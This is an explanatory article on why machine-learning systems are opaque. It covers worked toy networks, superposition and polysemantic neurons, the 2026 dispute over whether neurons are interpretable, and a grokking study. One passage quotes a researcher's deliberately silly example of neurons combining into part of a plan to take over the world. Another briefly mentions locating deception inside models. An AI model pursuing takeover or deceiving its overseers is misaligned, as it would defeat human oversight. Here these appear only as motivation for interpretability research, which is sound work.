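# Black-box machine learning: systems whose outputs people can read and whose inner workings they cannot

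## What makes a machine-learning system a black box?

In computing, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. The term comes up most often with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers are all built this way. Engineers choose the system's overall design and write the code that trains it. Training then sets the numbers that produce the system's outputs, billions of them in a large system, and the engineers mostly cannot explain what those numbers do together.

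Philosophers call this opacity. A system is opaque to a person when its inner workings are hard or impossible for that person to understand, and a good deal of confusion about black boxes comes from not specifying the person. Opacity is stranger in machines, because people made them, but the problem is much older than computers. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that writers long used the word "sympathy" for cosmic or psychological mechanisms whose start and end they could see but whose process in between was invisible. It also points out that people have no access to much of what their own brains do.

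### A network small enough to read

Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds the results together with a fixed offset, called the bias. It then applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common version outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The neuron passes on the resulting number, which is its activation for that input. Without the non-linear function, a stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the numbers flow from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output.

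Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output. Its job is to put out 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. These settings do it:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network consists of nine numbers (six weights and three biases, two of which are zero), and a person can read it. The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ becomes active only when both are, and the output subtracts a multiple of h₂ from h₁. *Breaking Through*, a chapter from a university course on neural networks, notes that in 1969 people could already set weights like these by hand for a function they knew, but had no broadly effective way of finding them automatically.

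Training sets the weights automatically. Suppose the last weight had started at −1 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, where the right answer is 0. The training code works out for each weight which direction of change would shrink this error and how sharply, then moves the weight a small step that way. To keep the sums short, let only the two output weights move, each by 0.1 × the error × the activation it multiplies. The weight on h₁ falls from 1 to 0.8 and the weight on h₂ from −1 to −1.1, so the output on (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.5. But the same change lowers the output on (1, 0) to 0.8, when it should be 1. A step on that example raises it to 0.82. After many rounds over the four cases, the two weights settle close to 1 and −2. This procedure is called gradient descent, and in a real network it moves all the weights at once.

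The examples fix the answers but don't specify what h₁ and h₂ should stand for. A quite different network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, gives the same four answers by comparing the inputs instead of counting them. Someone who saw only these four answers could not tell which network produced them. On the pair (2, 0), which was not among the examples, the counting network gives 0 and the comparing network gives 2.

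### Deep Blue and AlexNet

A program that people write by hand has little or none of this looseness. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe their IBM chess machine of the same name, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. They attribute its success to a purpose-built search chip, heavy use of parallel hardware and a complex evaluation function, among other things. The machine searched sequences of moves and replies, examining about 200 million positions a second on average, and used the evaluation function to score the position at the end of each sequence. The designers took the terms of that function from chess books and added more to address known weaknesses of chess computers. If Deep Blue preferred a strange bishop move, an engineer could in principle find the sequence of moves behind it and the terms that made the final position score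 well, and each term would mean something to a chess player.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. They chose the number and arrangement of its layers but wrote no rules for recognizing features such as ears or wheels. Instead, the training code set some 60 million weights using about 1.2 million labelled photographs in a thousand categories. Anyone with a copy of AlexNet can print out the weights, but none comes with a description of what it does.

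Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* opens with a 1976 quotation from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research: "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes; they are artifacts that have been designed". Newell and Simon added that people can open them up and look inside. Both claims hold for Deep Blue. People can also open up AlexNet, but nobody designed what they find there, at least not number by number.

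The idea that people who teach a machine will understand less of how it works goes back at least to Turing (1950). Turing estimated that a program would need no more than about a thousand million binary digits of storage to do well in his imitation game, now known as the Turing test. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He therefore proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing was making a forecast with little evidence, since he had tried to teach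 only one child machine and did not count the experiment as a success. He was nevertheless right that when people no longer have to write a machine's rules, they also don't learn what those rules are.

### Opaque to whom, and why

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) examines systems that sort people and their affairs, such as credit scoring, search engines and spam filters, and distinguishes three reasons why outsiders cannot see into them. A company or state may keep the workings secret, most people may lack the expertise to read them, or the machine learning itself may be hard to understand because of its scale and because people do not reason by adjusting a huge number of values at once. The distinction matters because publishing the workings ends secrecy and an expert can make up for a layperson's lack of knowledge, but neither helps with a network that experts cannot read.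 *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) observes that COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, appears to be closed only because it is proprietary.

Burrell did not define opacity, an omission that *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, mildly criticizes. The essay treats the opacity peculiar to machine learning as a variant of the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements count as relevant can vary from person to person.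 For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers trivial.

Deep Blue was also opaque by this definition, because no one can follow a search of 200 million positions a second. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, where scientists choose the equations themselves and still cannot follow the calculation. So the inability to follow every step does not distinguish AlexNet from Deep Blue.

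Doboszewski and Elder summarise a distinction drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge (2022) between not knowing *how* a network learns and not knowing *what* it has learned. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied how networks learn. They tracked the information that each hidden layer carried about the input and the right answer during training, and reported that training passed through two phases. (Later work found that this result depends heavily on the non-linear step in the neurons.) Their data were dots on a sphere that stood for nothing in particular, so the study could not reveal what a network learns about any real subject. Chang and colleagues (2018), working in particle physics, studied what networks had learned. They trained networks to detect traces of a hypothetical new particle, then removed all information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. For one version of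 the particle, removing its mass was enough to destroy the network's ability to tell signal from background. For another version, the network kept some of that ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, after which it could only guess. This showed the physicists what the network had relied on without their having to examine its weights. It helped a great deal that their data came from simulations, so they already knew which quantities to try.

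Deep Blue's builders programmed its chess knowledge into it, so they knew almost all of what it used to choose a move. AlexNet learned to classify images from labelled examples, and much of what it learned was unknown even to the people who trained it. When people call a trained network a black box, they usually seem to mean that they don't know what it has learned, even when they talk about the number of calculations it performs.

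Some terms for opacity imply that it is permanent, which is a separate question from whether a system is opaque now. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know the reason for an output. It is "shallow" when a bank could find out why its system refused a customer credit but does not tell the customer, "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know, and "deep" when no analyst could possibly know. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they contain too much for anyone to go through, from systems that are opaque in principle. They say virtually everything trained on large datasets is both, though they allow that small learned models, such as the nine-number network, may be transparent. Their reasons are too weak to support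 the phrase "in principle". One is that people may not *yet* know the mathematics that governs a system, but this describes only the present state of research. Another is that the system set part of its own program without human oversight. That explains why nobody knows at the start what the program contains, but people might still find out, just as chemists work out the structure of molecules that nobody designed.

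Humphreys is open to a similar complaint. He calls the opacity of simulations essential, but grants that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations. If a better description could remove the opacity, its cause was the lack of that description, and perhaps not human nature.

### Having the numbers and understanding them

A machine-learning system can be a black box even to someone with complete or nearly complete access to it. Suppose one person pays to use a language model through a company's service. She types a question and reads an answer, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Another person downloads the same model, whose makers publish the weights. He can look up any of its billions of numbers, record every activation while it produces a word, or change a weight and run the question again. He still cannot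 say in general why the model gave one answer and not another.

Doboszewski and Elder report a scheme by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who separates knowledge of how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code implements it, and how the program actually ran on particular hardware and input data. Someone with a trained network's weights can have the code and a full record of the run without being able to work out from them how the algorithm functions as a whole. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody would know how to recognise turbulence or temperature. A printout of AlexNet would present the same difficulty. Researchers who study trained networks also worry about superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons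 by letting them overlap. If so, even a single neuron may have no single meaning.

A system can also be a black box simply because people lack access to its workings, even if it involves no machine learning. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The program was a black box to everyone who saw only the replies, but presumably not to Turing, who wrote it and could have explained it by sharing the program. The makers of a large language model have no comparable explanation to share. Customers of a paid service therefore face two barriers, the lack of access to the model's weights and the lack of an explanation of how those weights produce its outputs, and publishing the weights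 would remove only the first.

Full access is still very valuable because every experiment on a model's inner workings requires it. An outsider who can only use the service is limited to asking questions and comparing answers, as with the counting network and the comparing network.

### Which parts of an AI product are opaque

Only part of a working chatbot is a black box, because people wrote some of it and training produced the rest. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes Humphreys's later view that people build the hardware, the software and the architecture of a network while the computer constructs "the details of the internal representations". Ratti thinks Humphreys makes too much of this division, because scientists keep control over other parts of the system, but he accepts that it exists. In his example from psychiatry,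 specialists used to choose the brain-scan measurements they thought relevant, such as cortical thickness, and give those to the learning program. A network can now make its own measurements, called embeddings, from the raw image, and it is then hard to tell how they came about or whether a psychiatrist would recognise any of them.

| Part | What it does | Can a programmer read it? |
|---|---|---|
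| Tokeniser | Cuts text into pieces and gives each a number | Yes, it is a list with a rule for applying it |
| Embeddings | Turn each piece, or a whole document, into a long row of numbers | No |
| Main model | Computes how likely each possible next piece is | No |
| Sampling code | Picks the next piece from those likelihoods | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions in plain words ahead of the user's message | The words, yes; their effect on the model, no |
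| Reward model | Scores answers during training, after learning from people's choices between answers | No |
| Learned filters | Flag requests or answers as harmful | No |
| Grader models | Mark another model's work, in tests or in training | The marking instructions, yes; the marking, no |
| Code for tools, logs and billing | Connects the model to everything else | Yes |

A good share of the system's parts are readable, but they have little influence on what the user sees, since the sampling code only draws from likelihoods that the main model has already computed. Companies could replace some of the learned parts with hand-written ones. For example, anyone can check a filter that is a list of forbidden words, but it misses every harmful request that avoids those words, which is why companies train filters instead.

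Users never interact directly with the reward model, but it adds to the opacity of the system. In the nine-number network, the right answers were 0 and 1, so anybody could see what the corrections were meant to produce. There is no such table of right answers for replying to a letter of complaint, so developers train one network, the reward model, to imitate people's preferences and use its scores to correct the main model. The people who gave the preferences can say what they liked, but they can't read what the reward model learned from their choices, which is another case of what-opacity. The main model's weights then move towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

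## Why can the people who train a network not read what it has learned?

Gradient descent, the training procedure of the previous section, moves each weight in whichever direction shrinks the error in the output. Engineers express that error as a single number, called the loss. For one weight *w* and one example, the step is

new *w* = old *w* − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers pick in advance. No term in this formula measures how easily a person could understand the resulting network. If one set of weights is tidy and another is a tangle, but both give the same outputs, they have the same loss.

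Suppose someone runs the counting network and the comparing network from the previous section side by side and averages their outputs. The combined network has four hidden neurons and also answers every case correctly, so its loss is zero too, but half of each answer comes from counting and half from comparing. On the pair (2, 0) it gives 1, which neither method gives by itself. A person could still work out how four hidden neurons produce their answers, especially with a hint. A large network may combine a great many partial methods in this way, and nobody knows beforehand that they are there.

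*The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats and endorses the truism that networks are grown like plants rather than constructed like bridges. The essay also notes that engineers had working steam engines well before they had thermodynamics. The steam engine is the more hopeful comparison, because people did eventually understand how it worked. Training code that ignores readability does not work against it, so a network could turn out readable by accident.

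### Following the learning

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that people mostly cannot follow training closely enough to know why each weight ended up where it did. If they could, they would have much less need to decipher the finished network. Stein and Raidl define learning opacity as not understanding how the weights change during training or the phenomena that arise as they change. This is close to what Boge called not knowing *how* a network learns. Stein and Raidl trace it to sensitive dependence on initial conditions, feedback and context sensitivity, which scientists know from complex natural systems.

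Sensitive dependence means that a small difference at the start can grow into a large one. An example is the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population in which each generation's size x determines the next as 4x(1 − x). Start one population at 0.51 and another at 0.52. After one generation they are at 0.9996 and 0.9984, closer together than they began. After two they are at 0.0016 and 0.0064, and after ten at 0.53 and 0.996.

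Engineers choose the probability distribution from which the computer draws a network's random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite work from 2010 in which changing only that distribution's parameters shifted the error on new examples by up to 12%. In work from 2015, a network learned its task with one setting but never reached a solution with another. One cause is saturation, in which the starting weights push many neurons into a range where their non-linear function is almost flat. The slopes in the update formula are then close to zero, so the weights hardly change.

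Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the analogy with nature is imperfect. A meteorologist cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, so small errors in the starting data ruin a long forecast. Machine-learning researchers have the starting weights, the data and the code, and the learning algorithm is a complete description of the process. But they cannot anticipate, even roughly, what a given way of setting the starting weights will do before they run the algorithm, so they choose one largely by guesswork and then adjust.

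Each weight's step depends on the current values of the other weights and affects their next steps. This feedback occurs even in the nine-number network, where the weight on h₁ fell to 0.8 because the output on (1, 1) was too high. If the weight on h₂ had already been −2 instead of −1, the output would have been right and the weight on h₁ would not have changed. To explain why one weight has its value, a person would have to trace the values of all the others at every earlier step.

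Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to that between predators and prey, whose numbers limit each other. For many such systems, no one can write down a formula that gives the later state directly, and researchers have no usable one for the weights of a realistic network. Stein and Raidl say feedback "might be a source" of the difficulty. Researchers therefore train many networks and generalise from the results, which exposes them to the usual problems of statistics. Stein and Raidl mention experiments that favour the result their designers hoped for, poorly defined concepts, and findings that others could not reproduce.

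Context sensitivity in a network means that what it learns depends on its training data and the order in which it sees them. In a 2009 experiment by Yoshua Bengio and co-workers, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new images depended on whether it first trained on easy cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and for how long. Stein and Raidl's most striking case is from 2017, when Koh and Liang flipped a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images by changing a single training image in a way the eye cannot detect. They were looking for a harmful change, so the case is weak evidence about everyday variation in data, but it shows that a person can inspect a training set closely and still miss something that greatly affects what the network learns.

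Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. They add that methods for reducing opacity, other than building readable systems from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their argument does not fully support that claim. The small network might learn to count or to compare, depending on its starting weights, but someone who knew nothing about its training could still tell from the finished weights which method it uses. Stein and Raidl themselves distinguish learning opacity from not knowing what the network has learned, and say only that progress on learning opacity would most likely help with the other problem. Their argument does give good reason to think that records of the training will not explain the weights, so an explanation has to start from the finished network.

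### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious first step is to study one neuron at a time. A researcher runs thousands of inputs through the network, notes which ones make a given neuron most active, and looks for what those inputs have in common. Sometimes they share a clear feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to French text and little else. It also describes one that responds to six short runs of text with no apparent connection. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. In another small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

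A network can also spread one concept or fact across many neurons, which is called a distributed representation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. A researcher who finds a neuron for French may therefore not have found everything in the network that relates to French. And a researcher who sees the InceptionV1 neuron become active cannot tell from it alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

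For several years, most researchers attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, the overlapping of features mentioned in the previous section.

### Five features in two neurons

The activations of two neurons, each of which can be positive or negative, give a point on a plane, and a feature corresponds to a direction on that plane. If there are only two features, each can have its own neuron. Their directions are then at right angles, so the strength of one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. But if five features would be useful to the network, such as French text, cooking, football, computer code and legal language, the most even arrangement puts neighbouring directions 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

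| Feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cooking | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Football | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Code | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Legal | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds to all five features and neuron 2 to four of them, so both are polysemantic. Every feature except French involves both neurons, so the representation is also distributed.

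To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. A feature that is present gives 1 on its own check, cos 72° = 0.31 on the checks for its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 on the checks for the other two features. The unwanted readings on the other features' checks are called interference. If only one feature is present, the later layer can remove the interference with a threshold. It subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces anything negative with zero, as the neurons of the previous section did with their bias and non-linear step.

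| Feature | Reading, French only | After threshold | Reading, French and football | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Football | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 + 1.00 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Code | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.50 | 0 |
| Legal | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.50 | 0 |

When French is the only feature present, it alone passes the threshold. In a French football report, French and football both fall below the threshold, and the only feature that passes is cooking, which lies between them and is absent from the text. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* has a similar case in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple". This error doesn't occur with neighbouring features such as French and cooking, which together give 1.31 each and easily pass the threshold.

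This packing is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the five features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Out of 100,000 texts, about 4,800 contain exactly one feature and about 100 contain two or more. A network using the pentagon gives a wrong answer on roughly half of those 100. A network that reserved its two neurons for two of the features would miss at least one feature in about 3,000 texts. But if each feature were present in half of all texts, the network using the pentagon would be wrong on half of the texts, and it might do better to represent two features properly and drop the rest.

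Researchers call a feature sparse if it is rarely active, and most of the things a text can be about are sparse. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that in toy models the most common and important features have their own neurons, while the many rarer ones share. Larger networks gain more from this sharing, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, so features interfere with each other much less than in the pentagon.

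If large networks are packed this way, a neuron's mix of meanings is nearly arbitrary. French and legal language share neuron 1 only because it was a convenient way to fit them in. This is why many researchers stopped trying to read neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that split a model's activations into features.

The pentagon only illustrates what a network could do, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that real networks do it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. The simplest needs only two features and two neurons. Suppose French sets both neurons to 0.71, and cooking sets one to 0.71 and the other to −0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles.

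### The cat-and-car neuron again

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

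He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The response to pool tables is good evidence for the V shape, because no one would expect it from a detector of cats and cars.

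An earlier explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, said that researchers had looked for a hidden common property in neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. If Cammarata is right, they had not tried the right property, which is an easy mistake when the test depends on someone thinking of the answer first. Head Topics reports that he softened the claim on 30 October. In the revised essay, he accepts that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and treats the V shape as what they share. This departs less from the 2020 account, but it still removes the arbitrariness that was the reason for inferring superposition.

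*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah, now says no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second example.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things because they are short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret.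 Instead, they had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds. This is evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, though it may not carry over to language models, since a classifier that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories probably needs far fewer features than a model that has to handle any text.

For most of the neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to its original meaning, and then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The meanings look unrelated to someone who sees only the first and last. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier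 model that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

He also remarks that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a statement about the observer. The usual definition is consistent with this, since it refers to things that *look* unrelated. But a keen enough observer can find a connection between almost any two things, and a link that depends on a translation from Bengali should be checked independently.

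### What the percentages count

In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

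A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The activations of the neurons in the previous section never went below zero, but in many current language models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can have either sign. Cammarata counts the inputs that drive a neuron strongly positive separately from those that drive it strongly negative. If a neuron responded to French when positive and to tax law when negative, Cammarata would count two poles with one meaning each, rather than one neuron with two unrelated meanings.

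| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Coverage | 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Test | A short explanation accounts for over half the variation in activation | One main meaning | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

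The tests differ even when the model is the same. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A neuron can fail that test even if it has one main meaning. Cammarata mentions one that activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. "The *Titanic*" fairly describes what the neuron mainly responds to, but might account for less than half of the variation in its activation.

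Some of the increase comes from better tools. When an automated tool flagged apparently unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, the neuron was often responding because the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. But nobody has separated the effect of better tools from that of an easier test. The newsletter thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, says the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. With a sample of 500 neurons, chance would shift the 70% figure by only about four points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning" creates much more doubt than the sample size.

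That definition is too loose for Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata partly addresses this objection in the essay, where he grants that his percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. He says he kept a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. This is a reasonable answer to superposition, where the dispute is over whether the groupings are arbitrary, but it is less useful for predicting what a neuron will do next.

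### Testing the descriptions

Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, according to an MIT Technology Review article relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). Calling it a hunch has become harder to defend since 10 November, when Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one they studied, then tested whether the descriptions could predict anything.

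Given a neuron's description, a separate judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "cooking" will usually be enough to pick out a recipe from random text. A stricter test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were spurious. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata is one of the five authors, all of whom gave Goodfire as their affiliation, so this is not independent confirmation.

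Shone and Dunlap provide evidence from outside the company. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the word "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron becomes active does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that when a fact was distributed over many neurons, those neurons generally stood for concepts related to it, which suggests that a distributed representation can still be readable.

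These results have made the case against reading neurons directly weaker than it was in 2023, at least for open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some will.

### Combining the neurons

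Researchers can know what each neuron responds to and still not know what the network will do. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that they may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but combinations are a real difficulty because 1,000 neurons form almost half a million pairs, and a computation may involve far more than two neurons at a time.

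According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. This figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two describe different things, just as someone can own a dictionary that defines 90% of a language's words and still be unable to speak the language. Hilton's figure is presumably a rough judgement, as nobody has an agreed way to measure the workings of a whole model.

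Cammarata argues that understanding one part of a network makes the rest easier to understand, just as each solved clue in a crossword limits the answers to the others. The whole network may therefore be easier to understand than a single part chosen for its importance, such as whatever produces deception. He also suggests, though he calls the idea highly speculative, that this effect could be most of what interpretability needs. But a crossword has a fixed number of clues, and a substantial number of neurons matter for each step of a large model's work.

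Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the processing of any one token seems to depend mostly on a small share of the neurons.

On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same kind of measurement for 23 open models, with the permitted rise in loss held at 2.9%. According to the post, the Goodfire figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token. Counting it raises the share that stays switched on from about 8% to about 18%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9%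 in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has yet to publish its test of Cammarata's 90% figure. Even if the figure holds for every model tested, someone with a correct description of each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 would still have to work out how some 286,000 of them combine on a single token.

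## How much can researchers now see inside a large model?

Researchers have fully worked out how the neurons combine in some very small networks, and one of these gives a good idea of what a complete explanation looks like.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, layers of neurons do further calculation on each list, and every layer adds its result to the list. This network had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons, whereas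 large language models have dozens of each.

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network learned something else. It turns each input *a* into an angle, 2πk*a*/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then gets the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities from school trigonometry such as

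cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle returns to the start. The network scores a possible answer *c* by computing cos(2πk(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost the same as the right one. With k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

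Nanda and his co-workers found this pattern in the weights and then tested it. A formula built from the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's also lowered the loss. These two results suggest that the 5% the formula left out was mostly noise.

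The explanation also accounted for a sudden improvement during training. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. Because the researchers knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure them throughout training, and they found that the circular method had been growing steadily before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, a training setting that pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Knowing what the network had learned thus helped explain how it learned, whereas Stein and Raidl expected progress on the second question to help with the first.

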